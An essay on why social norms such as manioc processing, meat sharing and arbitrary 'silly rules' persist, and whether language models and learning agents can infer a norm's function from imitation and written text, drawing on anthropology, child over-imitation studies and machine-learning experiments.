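In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that the people who process manioc do not know why the work is necessary. Boiling removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, so a mother who only boiled it would think it was safe. The remaining cyanide could cause goitre or nerve damage years later, when nobody would connect the illness with her cooking. Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, meaning that their users cannot readily see how or why they work, and concludes that people must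 follow them on faith. As further evidence, he notes that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in Africa.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, reply that most of the steps have effects anyone can notice. The laborious early steps make the manioc less bitter and stop it from making people violently ill. To account for the two days of waiting, they asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on Tukanoan manioc, whether waiting changes the bread. Dufour answered that waiting gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture, both of which Tukanoans prefer, and that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort".

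However, the Tukanoans may have come to like sour bread because their mothers always made it that way. Mercier and Morin concede this and propose having people from various cultures taste bread made from rested and unrested manioc. If nearly everyone preferred the rested kind, taste could sustain the practice without faith in tradition, but if only Tukanoans did, the question would stay open.

The African comparison also has a rival explanation. The body converts cyanide into a much less toxic substance, but it needs sulphur from dietary protein to do so, according to ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development network. People who eat plenty of fish and game might therefore stay healthy on manioc that would harm people who eat less protein.

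The dispute is about how the habit of resting manioc spread, so measuring more cyanide would not settle it. If cooks rest the manioc to improve the bread, removing the last of the cyanide is a function of resting it only if this also helped the habit spread, for instance because people copied healthier households. Mercier and Morin quote several writers who treat manioc as a standard example of blind imitation, so a model could easily learn Henrich's explanation without the objection to it. It would be fairer to ask a model about each step of the explanation separately, since the evidence differs from step to step.

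### Rival functions for meat sharing

Pooling meat evens out the supply, whatever people's reasons for doing it, so the insurance account of the meat-sharing rule easily passes the first check. Its difficulties start when we compare it with rival explanations.

One rival explanation is tolerated theft, which the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones applied to food sharing in the 1980s. Suppose the value of meat to a family is the square root of its weight in kilograms. A hunter has 16 kg and his neighbour has none. If the neighbour takes 4 kg, the hunter's value falls from 4 to about 3.46, a loss of 0.54, while the neighbour gains 2. The neighbour has much more reason to fight for the meat than the hunter has to defend it, so the hunter lets it go. If luck varies from day to day, everybody ends up with a steadier supply, even without an agreement to share risk. The norm may then have little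 effect, because hungry neighbours would have taken the meat anyway.

Another rival explanation is signalling. Killing large game is difficult, and giving the meat away shows the whole camp who can do it. The hunter may gain allies, mates or deference in return. Hawkes, who doubts the insurance account, has argued for an explanation of this sort.

These accounts make different predictions about an able-bodied man who never hunts. If sharing is insurance that depends on everyone contributing, the others should eventually stop feeding him. Under tolerated theft he eats whenever he is hungry and nearby, and under signalling he eats because he is part of the audience. Giving every household a freezer would separate the accounts less well. A freezer reduces the need for insurance and gives a hunter more reason to defend his meat, so insurance and tolerated theft both predict less sharing, and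 only signalling gives him a reason to keep sharing as before.

All three explanations for meat sharing appear in the literature that models learn from, and researchers still disagree about which is correct. A test that marks "insurance" correct and "signalling" wrong therefore measures whether a model agrees with whoever wrote the test.

### Norms that harm

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that his colleagues were too quick to assume that any lasting custom must be useful, and described many customs that damaged people's health or happiness. Chinese foot binding is a well-known harmful norm. For centuries, families tightly bound young girls' feet to keep them small, which often left the girls disabled for life.

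The political scientist Gerry Mackie proposed in 1996 that families bound their daughters' feet because they expected respectable families to reject a bride with natural feet. Any family that stopped alone would hurt its daughter's chances of marrying well, even if every family would have been better off stopping together. Reformers got around this by forming associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.

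If Mackie is right, foot binding had a function in the sense used here, because its effect on a girl's marriage prospects explains why it persisted. But the norm created the need it met. Once enough families stopped, binding a girl's feet no longer helped her marry. Like norms sustained only by punishment, the practice could last without making the group better off.

### Silly rules

A silly rule is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow. They also carry far more arrows than they need; on nine foraging trips they took 402 and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with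 bright feathers, and the others mock him.

Calling a rule silly is a claim about its effects, and that claim needs checking too. Some Native American peoples cook maize with ash or lime, and Henrich and Henrich note that this frees niacin, a vitamin whose absence causes the disease pellagra. An observer who had never heard of niacin might have called adding ash a silly rule, like the one about dark feathers.

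Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people see whether their group still enforces its rules. A group is worth belonging to if bystanders will step in when somebody cheats you, but serious offences may be too rare to show whether they would. People's reactions to breaches of a dress code can show this more often and with less at stake.

In their model, two members of a group meet at random, along with a third person who may break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. The third person obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the third person obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. If a share *θ* of members are punishers, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is

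*θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1

Members can leave for a payoff of 0, so membership is worthwhile only if *θ* is above one half.

Group members do not know *θ*, the share of punishers, so they estimate it as *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* stands for the punishers they have seen and *β* for the non-punishers. Someone with long experience might start with 30 and 20, an estimate of 0.6. One more non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, about 0.59. After an upheaval, such as an influx of strangers, the same person might start with 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 0.4, so a member may abandon a good group because of one unlucky interaction. Silly rules add interactions without replacing the important ones. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, members observe ten bystanders for every important interaction instead of one.

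Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people. When members' confidence was shaken but 60% were still punishers, about 75% of the groups with many silly rules lasted through 250 important interactions per member, and they kept an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the share of punishers had actually fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

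Silly rules were only a burden when members were already confident. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in each interaction to show that they will punish. If they give up 0.02 each time, they lose 0.2 over ten interactions, which cancels what a victim gains on average from an important rule when *θ* is 0.6. With a loss of 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly.

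The argument depends on the same people enforcing both kinds of rule. In the model, each member either always punishes or never does. If real people scold their neighbours about hats but ignore theft, a well-enforced dress code would give false reassurance that theft is punished too.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) propose a different benefit, which is practice. They trained populations of 12 software agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward. Eight agents at a time moved around a small simulated world eating berries, each worth 4 points. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Agents could also zap one another, in which case the attacker lost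 20 points and the target lost 35.

Some populations had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour change visible to the other agents, and any agent that zapped a marked one gained a net 15 points. A third set of populations had this rule and a silly one, under which eating a certain harmless berry also left a mark.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came so long after they ate it. They did learn to avoid it under the important rule, and they learned faster when the silly rule was added. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the silly rule raised the group's total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also tested agents alone in a room with a single object, and those that had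 trained with the silly rule were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

Their explanation is that zapping an offender takes the same skill whichever rule the offender broke. A second taboo led to more offences early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents learned to avoid forbidden berries only after others had learned to punish reliably. In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the benefit of the second taboo tended to be larger with more players and with slower poison, though it did not rise steadily with either.

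The simulation shows that a silly rule can benefit a group, but not how a group would come to have one. The experimenters supplied both the rules and the reward for punishing, so the agents could not invent a silly rule or copy one from a more successful group. The advantage also faded later in training, when agents had learned to enforce rules but were still burdened by a pointless taboo. The simulated populations had no newcomers, so the benefit might last longer in a real society, where there are always children who need the practice.

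In both accounts, the benefit comes from having some easy rule that everyone enforces. It would then be misleading to ask a model what the dark feathers are for, because the Awá would gain just as much from a rule requiring bright ones.

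## Copying norms without knowing their purpose, in people and in models

A group can keep a useful practice that nobody understands only if learners copy steps that seem useless. Suppose a family has one cook per generation, and each new cook has a 10% chance of dropping a step whose purpose she can't see. The step has about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 90% if each cook has only a 1% chance of dropping it.

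People copy closely even when a step does nothing. Psychologists use the term "over-imitation" for copying actions that contribute nothing to the visible goal.

### Children who copy useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to stop children from over-imitating. They first trained 63 three- to five-year-olds to spot useless actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers and added pointless steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing its lid. The children said which actions were necessary and which were silly, and the experimenter praised correct answers.

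The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent puzzle object, again adding a useless step. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room. A comparison group of 62 children opened the same objects without watching him first, and few of them touched the useless mechanisms. The odds that a child would operate the useless mechanism were 5, 22 or 147 times higher after watching him, depending on the object. Children who had done best in the training copied him as much as the others did.

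The experimenter then told the children that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the three objects, the children still operated the useless mechanisms about as often as before. On the third they did so less often, but about four times as often as the comparison group.

In a further experiment, he warned 29 other children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. They copied him about as often as the unwarned children had. This is limited evidence that the warning had no effect, because there were few children and each tried only one of two objects. For one object, the difference from the unwarned children had a *p*-value of about 0.10, so a larger study might have found that the warning reduced copying.

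When the children copied what the adult did to an object, they did not always copy how he moved. For one object, the useless step was rotating a metal basket, which he sometimes did using an awkwardly placed handle. Of the children who saw him use the handle and copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to turn the basket.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as evidence of how an unfamiliar object works. They tested this with an object in two halves, one with a useless mechanism and the other with a useful one. Children often copied the adult's useless action when a connector joined the halves, but when the halves stood apart, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even babies expect that objects can't push or pull one another without touching, so the children presumably saw that the useless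 action could not affect the separate half.

### Causes, conventions and costs

In *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning* (2010), Kenward, Karlsson and Persson suggest that five-year-olds who copied a useless action had learned a rule that people should do it. If the children had copied it because they thought it worked, they should have said so when asked. Most did not describe the useless action as necessary, though most said that a comparable useful action was. They could usually explain what the useful action did, but were unsure what the useless one was for.

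Someone who has learned a rule may also enforce it. In a later experiment by Kenward, reported in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012), most children protested when a puppet left out the useless step. They protested even when the puppet had already reached the goal, so they weren't just worried that it would fail.

Children also consider how many people perform a step. Science News' *Kids are selective imitators, not extreme copycats* describes experiments in which preschoolers watched adults get a prize out of a box. They copied a useless door-opening step when every adult did it, but rarely when only one did. If one adult out of four skipped the step, the children were willing to copy that adult. Evans, one of the researchers, suspects that children read a unanimous demonstration as "this is the way it is done".

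Keupp, Bancken and colleagues found in *Rational over-imitation* (2016) that preschoolers copied useless actions less when copying had a material cost. This is some evidence against the idea that children can't help believing the useless steps are necessary, because a child who believed that should accept the cost as long as the prize was worth more.

Adults over-imitate too. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An actor posing as a visitor opened it using several useless steps while real visitors watched. Most of the adults and most of the children then copied every step, although nobody had taught or pressured them to do so.

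Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a further possibility, which is that learners assume every action is relevant somehow, copy all of them, and refine the sequence later. This can be a sensible policy for someone who can't tell which steps matter. Let *q* be the chance that a puzzling step does something useful and *b* the benefit if it does. Let *r* be the chance that other people enforce the step and *s* the loss from being punished for leaving it out. If the step costs *c*, it is worth copying when

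*q* *b* + *r* *s* > *c*

If a step has a 10% chance of bringing a benefit worth 20 and there is no punishment, a learner should copy it when the effort it takes is less than 2 on the same scale. A learner who followed this rule would copy many easy steps that turn out to be useless and drop steps that take a lot of effort, much as the children did. The rule is also compatible with both explanations of over-imitation, because beliefs about how an object works affect *q* and beliefs about convention affect *r*.

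### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Copying keeps a practice going, but the practice also has to improve at some point. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked whether people can improve a device over several generations without learning how it works.

Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a ramp as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. The French research agency CNRS explains that the wheel rolls faster when the weights are close to the axis, and accelerates more when its centre of mass starts higher up, which requires placing the weights unevenly. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) reports that there were 14 chains of five people. Each person had a few attempts, and everyone after the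 first could see how the previous person had adjusted the weights.

By the end of the chains, the wheels on average rolled almost as fast as they could. To measure understanding, Derex and colleagues showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axis, and five in the position of the centre of mass. People at the end of a chain did no better on this test than people at the start.

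Derex and colleagues also tested letting participants pass on their theories of the wheel. The wheels improved at about the same pace as without the theories. Most of the theories were about a single noticeable factor, and people who inherited a wrong theory explored fewer arrangements. If your predecessor tells you that only the distance from the axis matters, you have little reason to try an uneven arrangement. Passing on a mistaken explanation with a practice can make the practice harder to improve.

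One objection is that the participants may have relied on understanding they already had. Most adults have some sense of how weight and balance affect a wheel. If everyone in a chain used this same modest knowledge to choose what to try next, their test scores would stay flat even though the knowledge helped. The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding rose along with speed.

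The wheel is also easier to improve than most norms. Each participant saw within seconds whether a change had helped, and could keep the best arrangement. Nobody gets such quick feedback on the Fijian fish taboos. Improving such a practice without understanding it would take many more people and much more time, or learners who copied healthier families.

In 2021, Harris, Boyd and Wood interviewed Hadza bow makers in Tanzania about the mechanics of their bows. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs in the design but not others. This suggests that craftsmen only partly understand why the designs they copy work, and people may have a similarly partial understanding of the norms they follow.

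### A newcomer among language models

A person who moves to a new community has to work out which of people's behaviors follow rules. In the lecture cited earlier for normative competence, Hadfield argued that anyone placed in any human community could do this by watching. Silly rules are a good test of the same ability in a language model because the model can't guess an arbitrary rule, whereas it might guess that a camp shares its food, since that rule is useful and common.

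In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 48 rules for writing messages. Some required a star emoji, exactly three paragraphs or the opening words "Great question!". Others required made-up words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". The community consisted of two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which were given the rule and followed it. The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and was not given the rule.

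The agents debated 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. The others shared their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's last message followed the rule, and otherwise replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the experiment went on. Learning the rule helped it, because seeing the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate.

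In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rules and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, did not solve the problem.

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call normative modules, which edit the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

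- Direct Edit rewrites a message to match transcripts of the community's conversations.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in words and then edits the message to fit the description.
- Contrastive also compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they ignored.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what the newcomer and each member seem to believe the rule is.

The modules helped a great deal, but their effect varied with the model that ran them. Messages followed the rule 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the most successful design, at 61%, although it never states the rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3. Extra reasoning about what the members thought of the newcomer barely helped, raising Theory of Mind's rate with Qwen3 from 20.0% to 21.1% on six of the rules.

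The agents followed rules that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61% of the time, but followed rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Part of this gap is a failure of execution, since a model can know that it should write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Other differences between rules are harder to explain this way. With Qwen3, Direct Edit began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

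### Private habits

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the community habits that were not rules. One member might write everything in lowercase, while the community required only a smiley face. Nobody ignored the newcomer for not copying a habit. An agent that paid attention to what the community enforced could therefore have learned the rule without copying the habits.

The newcomers copied both. Module-model pairs that followed the rule better also tended to copy the habits more, and many pairs copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which look at how members react, copied the habits somewhat less than the other modules did, but still often.

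The modules' descriptions show what went wrong. In one community, the only rule was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule but also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements. It also gave them purposes, such as using lightning bolts to mark paragraphs and stars to mark secondary points in lists. In another case, the Contrastive module missed the real rule, which required a star, and instead reported a member's habit of writing "velmish".

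The experiment makes the copying look worse than it is. The Direct Edit instructions call for a message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, so a module that copies the members' habits is following its instructions. Its copying is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could recognise a rule. The Theory of Mind instructions are a fairer test because they call for something that every member does and the newcomer doesn't.

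The measure of over-imitation also counts a message if it contains *any* of the habits. If an agent copies each of three habits in 40% of its messages, independently, then 78% of its messages will contain at least one (1 − 0.6³). An agent could therefore score higher for copying habits than for following the rule, even if it follows the rule more often than it copies any particular habit. This way of counting doesn't explain why modules wrote the habits into their descriptions of the rule, so those descriptions are stronger evidence that the modules could not tell the two apart.

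### When copying becomes expensive

Children copy less when copying has a drawback for them, so Wynn and colleagues tested whether the agents would too. They gave the members elaborate habits, such as opening each reply with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps of reasoning. They also limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Writing a sonnet would leave little room for the question or the rule.

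With nearly every combination of module and model, the newcomers answered fewer questions correctly and followed the rule less often. For Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both measures fell by more than half with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents had been imitating everything, and that the limit made this harder without making them more selective.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the elaborate habits may also have made the rule harder to notice. A single required emoji is easy to miss in a transcript full of sonnets and numbered lists, so some newcomers may have broken the rule because they never found it, rather than because they used their words on something else.

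The results also come from a narrow setting. A single newcomer always joined a community whose rules never changed, and every debate used questions from the same collection. The newcomer was a small model, and so were at least two of the three models that ran the modules. Stronger models may do better, but Claude Sonnet failed with memory alone, which suggests that a stronger model isn't always enough.

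Wynn and colleagues used rules about style, not morals, which they chose so that models could not rely on what they had learned in pretraining. A model that enters a community with a rule against lying has already been trained on many texts that praise honesty and condemn liars. People who break a moral rule are also often told exactly what they did wrong, which is much more informative than "No response." The experiment is therefore good evidence that these agents struggle to identify an unfamiliar rule from other agents' behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how they handle moral norms, and it can't show whether they learn what a norm achieves, because these rules only determined who could join in.

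### Whether copying everything is a defect

Indiscriminate copying can be useful. A young woman on Yasawa who copies every food taboo may give up octopus without any benefit, but she also avoids toxic fish. As long as other protein is easy to find, copying them all is safer for her than demanding evidence for each taboo.

The agents in the debates were in a different position, because a member's habit of writing "velmish" brought no benefit and nobody enforced it, so *q* *b* and *r* *s* were both zero. The newcomer could have found this out, since one member took part in the debate without the other's habits. The mistake was to ignore this evidence, even when the newcomer had more to lose by copying. Preschoolers seem to use both kinds of information, as they rarely copy a useless step that only one adult performs, and they copy less when they have more to lose by it.

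A model that copies everything can still pass on a norm's hidden function, but it also passes on habits that serve no purpose. If each learner in a chain adds one pointless habit and nobody drops any, the tenth learner inherits nine. People abandon some of these habits because they are a nuisance, and learners may prefer to copy someone who does well without them. AI agents that learn from one another would need a similar way to discard habits, or the useful steps would make up a shrinking share of what they pass on.

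## What text records about a norm's function and what training can recover

A language model in pretraining has only what people wrote down, whereas a newcomer to a camp can see who gets scolded and for what. The model may therefore miss a norm's function either because nobody wrote it down or because the model failed to learn it from the existing text.

### From the camp to the corpus

Suppose a hunter brings a peccary into camp and his neighbours divide it. A visiting anthropologist weighs the portions, notes who complains, asks people why they share, and reports all of this in a monograph. A textbook shortens the monograph to one line about foragers sharing meat, websites repeat that line, and a developer collects all of these texts as training data. The data then contain the one-line version far more often than the monograph, although the monograph is much better evidence about what the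 sharing norm does.

Some kinds of writing reveal more about a norm's function than others. Proverbs and etiquette guides give rules, usually without their conditions. Disputes are more useful. If a woman complains that her brother-in-law kept a whole tapir, and he answers that he has fed her family all month, a reader learns that both are keeping track of who has fed whom. Legal opinions are perhaps the best source of exceptions, since a judge who declines to apply a rule usually has to explain how the case differs from ordinary ones.

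Records of punishment show which rules a group enforces, but not which ones are important. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *Societal and technological progress* that breaking a rule may bring the same punishment whether or not the rule is critical for cooperation. They assume that people generally can't tell important rules from silly ones. If a village set the same fine for eating alone as for wearing the wrong feathers, someone reading its list of fines would have the same trouble.

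Stated reasons are the easiest part of the record to learn from, but they are often later rationalisations. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit norms, which they can't, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People follow implicit norms without consulting a reason and come up with one if asked. Split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can't communicate normally, are an extreme case. When the right hemisphere prompts an action, the speaking left hemisphere immediately invents a plausible explanation and gives it with confidence.

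Other people offer no reason. When researchers asked Hadza bow makers about their designs, most gave answers like "it is the Hadza way". A transcript of those interviews would record a useful practice but not what makes it useful.

### What never reaches the page

Much of the skill in following a norm is tacit. Someone who has divided many carcasses knows how to do it so that nobody feels slighted, but may be unable to describe how, and a written account will probably record only that the portions were fair.

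When people state a norm, they also leave out conditions that never vary where they live. In a camp without freezers, nobody mentions the lack of freezers as a reason to share meat. But a model would need information about such conditions when someone asks it to apply the norm elsewhere.

The largest gap in the written record may be the failures of groups that dropped a norm. Suppose 40 camps go through a run of bad hunting years, and half of them stop sharing food. Sixteen of the 20 camps that keep sharing survive, but only 5 of the 20 that stop do. An anthropologist who arrives afterwards finds 21 camps, 5 of which do well without sharing, and may report that sharing is optional. She can't interview anyone from the 15 camps that stopped sharing and broke up, which would have been the best evidence of the norm's function.

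People who write little leave few written accounts of their own norms, and outsiders write most of the other accounts. This skews both which norms a model knows and what it can learn about their functions.

### Two readings of the same sentences

Even a good record may not show what a norm is for. "Share meat" and "share food that comes in large, unpredictable amounts" are different rules, but among foragers most of the food that comes in large, unpredictable amounts is meat. Almost every sentence written about sharing therefore fits both rules. They differ in cases such as a huge find of honey, or a trapper who comes home with one small bird every day. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data fit two explanations about equally well, so more data of the same kind won't help to choose between them.

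Suppose a corpus has 1,005 sentences about sharing food. Of these, 1,000 are equally likely under both readings. The other five are about cases like the honey, and the functional reading gives each of them a probability of 0.9 where the surface reading gives 0.1, so each is nine times likelier under the functional reading. Suppose also that a learner starts with odds of 1 to 20 against the functional reading, perhaps because it is the more complicated one. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies these odds by nine for each of the five sentences and by one for all the others:

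(1/20) × 9⁵ = 59,049/20 ≈ 2,950

The five sentences bring the learner's odds to about 2,950 to 1 in favour of the functional reading. Two would have been enough to bring the odds to 4 to 1.

Pretraining scores the same sentences differently. A model's loss on a sentence is −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability it gave the sentence, and the unit is the nat. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 saves ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, on each of the five sentences and nothing on the rest. The average saving is

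(5 × ln 9)/1,005 ≈ 0.011 nats per sentence

If a typical sentence has 20 tokens and the model's loss is 2 nats per token, this is an improvement of less than 0.03%. Five good sentences are plenty for an ideal reasoner, who adds up the evidence, but they barely change the training loss, which averages it. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the loss whether the model had learned the functional reading.

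Even a small reduction in training loss can affect what a model learns, and models do learn facts that appear in only a few sentences. But a model can get the same reduction more simply by keeping the rule "share meat" and memorising honey and small birds as exceptions. This fits all 1,005 sentences as well as the functional reading does, but it would not help freelance photographers decide whether to pool their fees.

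The example also simplifies how a neural network learns. The network doesn't weigh two finished hypotheses against each other, and it may end up with a mixture of both readings or something else entirely. The calculation also treats the five sentences as independent. If all five retell one anthropologist's story about honey, they should count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds are 9 to 20, still against the functional reading. The saving in loss is 0.011 nats either way, because training scores each retelling separately. A much-repeated anecdote can therefore affect a model more than it should.

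The functional reading also describes when people share, which doesn't fully explain why. Insurance, tolerated theft and signalling could all lead people to share big, irregular hauls, so odds of 2,950 to 1 would still not establish the norm's function.

### Inferring what no sentence states

There is good evidence that models can learn things from training data that no single document contains. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from its training that is absent from its prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which researchers trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

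*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports harder cases. One model, trained on many documents that contained only partial clues about an unnamed city, could identify the city as Paris and answer questions that depended on this. Models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could define the function that linked them. In principle, a model could do the same with a norm. One ethnography might mention how fast meat spoils, another how often hunters fail, and a third who eats whose kill, and the model could combine these into the insurance account even if nobody had published it.

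A norm's function is a hypothesis that explains behaviour, so the closest parallel may be an experiment by Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the names of fictional chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, without any example dialogue. After seeing some typical replies, the model could correctly name at least one of the chatbots that would produce them. The training data already contained the right explanation, so the model only had to connect it with the replies. The same is true of meat sharing, which anthropologists have written about at length, but not of a taboo that nobody has explained.

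Models also pick up the background that a narrow set of examples comes from. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a 2026 paper, cites a case in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century in other respects too. The bird names contain nothing about those other respects, so the model must have connected the names with the period.

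However, *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on five language models that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. A model readily learns to associate a fact with an implication, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a model trained on accounts of several villages that avoid shark during pregnancy and have healthy babies may predict healthy babies in the next village that avoids shark. If those villages also paint their doors blue, the model may predict healthy babies wherever blue doors are mentioned.

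The experiments were also easier than the problem of the two readings in one respect. In the coin experiment, every training example was evidence about the hidden fact, so learning that fact improved the model's predictions throughout. Only five of the 1,005 sentences bore on the difference between the two readings. For norms, it matters more whether models can infer a hidden fact from evidence this sparse than whether they can infer one at all.

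### Learning about causes by reading

Knowing a norm's function means knowing what it causes, and there is an old argument that nobody can learn causes just by observing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that a system which only fits its data, with no reference to the world outside, can't get beyond associations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute this argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

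Lampinen and colleagues reply that text contains more than passive observations, because it includes reports of what happened when people intervened. For example, someone who reads a scientific paper can learn from experimental results without having run the experiment.

They tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to push a target variable as high as possible. A software agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In every recording, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems in which E depended heavily on D. The agent experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than simple rules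 did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far.

Another experiment closely resembles the problem of the two readings. Agents had to pick up the odd one out among objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. During training, the correct object was unique in all three ways, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict plain-language explanations that mentioned only one feature. When the researchers later gave each object a different unique feature, these agents chose the object that was unique in the feature their explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture.

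This is encouraging because human text contains many explanations, and one sentence about why people share could help distinguish two readings more than many sentences about sharing. But the agents relied on whichever feature the explanations mentioned, and nothing in their training could have shown that an explanation was wrong. A model that learns the Ju/'hoansi's own reason for naming children after grandparents may generalise according to that reason and miss any function related to paternity.

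Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had only been pretrained. They gave it four worked examples in which the answer always depended on one of the same two features, then a new case in which it depended on a third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Unlike a model advising a village, the agents could run their own experiments. In follow-up tests, merely observing a new system was not enough for them. A model cannot abolish a fish taboo in half of a village's households and count the poisonings. Its closest substitute is the written record of bans, reforms and migrations, which includes cases like the end of foot binding in China but is sparse for many norms.

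### When the better predictor behaves worse

In the example of the 1,005 sentences, the training score slightly favored the right reading, but a training score can also favor the wrong one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human. If the dashboard is in the camera's view, the network may learn to brake when the brake light is on. This predicts the human's braking very well, since the light comes on whenever the human brakes. It is useless when the network is driving, because the light won't come on until the car is already braking. A network trained without a view of the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

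De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game in which this seems to have happened. Of two imitators, only one received the car's recent path as input. It predicted the expert's actions better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but it drove only a little over half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4.

A model may rely on the word "meat" the way the car relies on the brake light. The word nearly always appears when people share, so it is a good cue for predicting text. It stops being useful when somebody asks about a case where it is missing. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from demonstrations, gives a closer parallel. If the cup always stands next to a bowl during training, a coffee-making robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

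Intervening can solve the brake light problem. If someone switches the light on by hand and the human driver doesn't brake, the light doesn't cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues' method needs either an expert to ask about such cases or an environment to experiment in, and pretraining on a fixed collection of text offers neither. Later work has looked for less demanding remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), which still calls causal confusion a common problem, uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking.

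Post-training on people's preferences doesn't necessarily help. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners had to infer a goal from people's choices between pairs of attempts. Even after many comparisons, they still relied on the wrong features.

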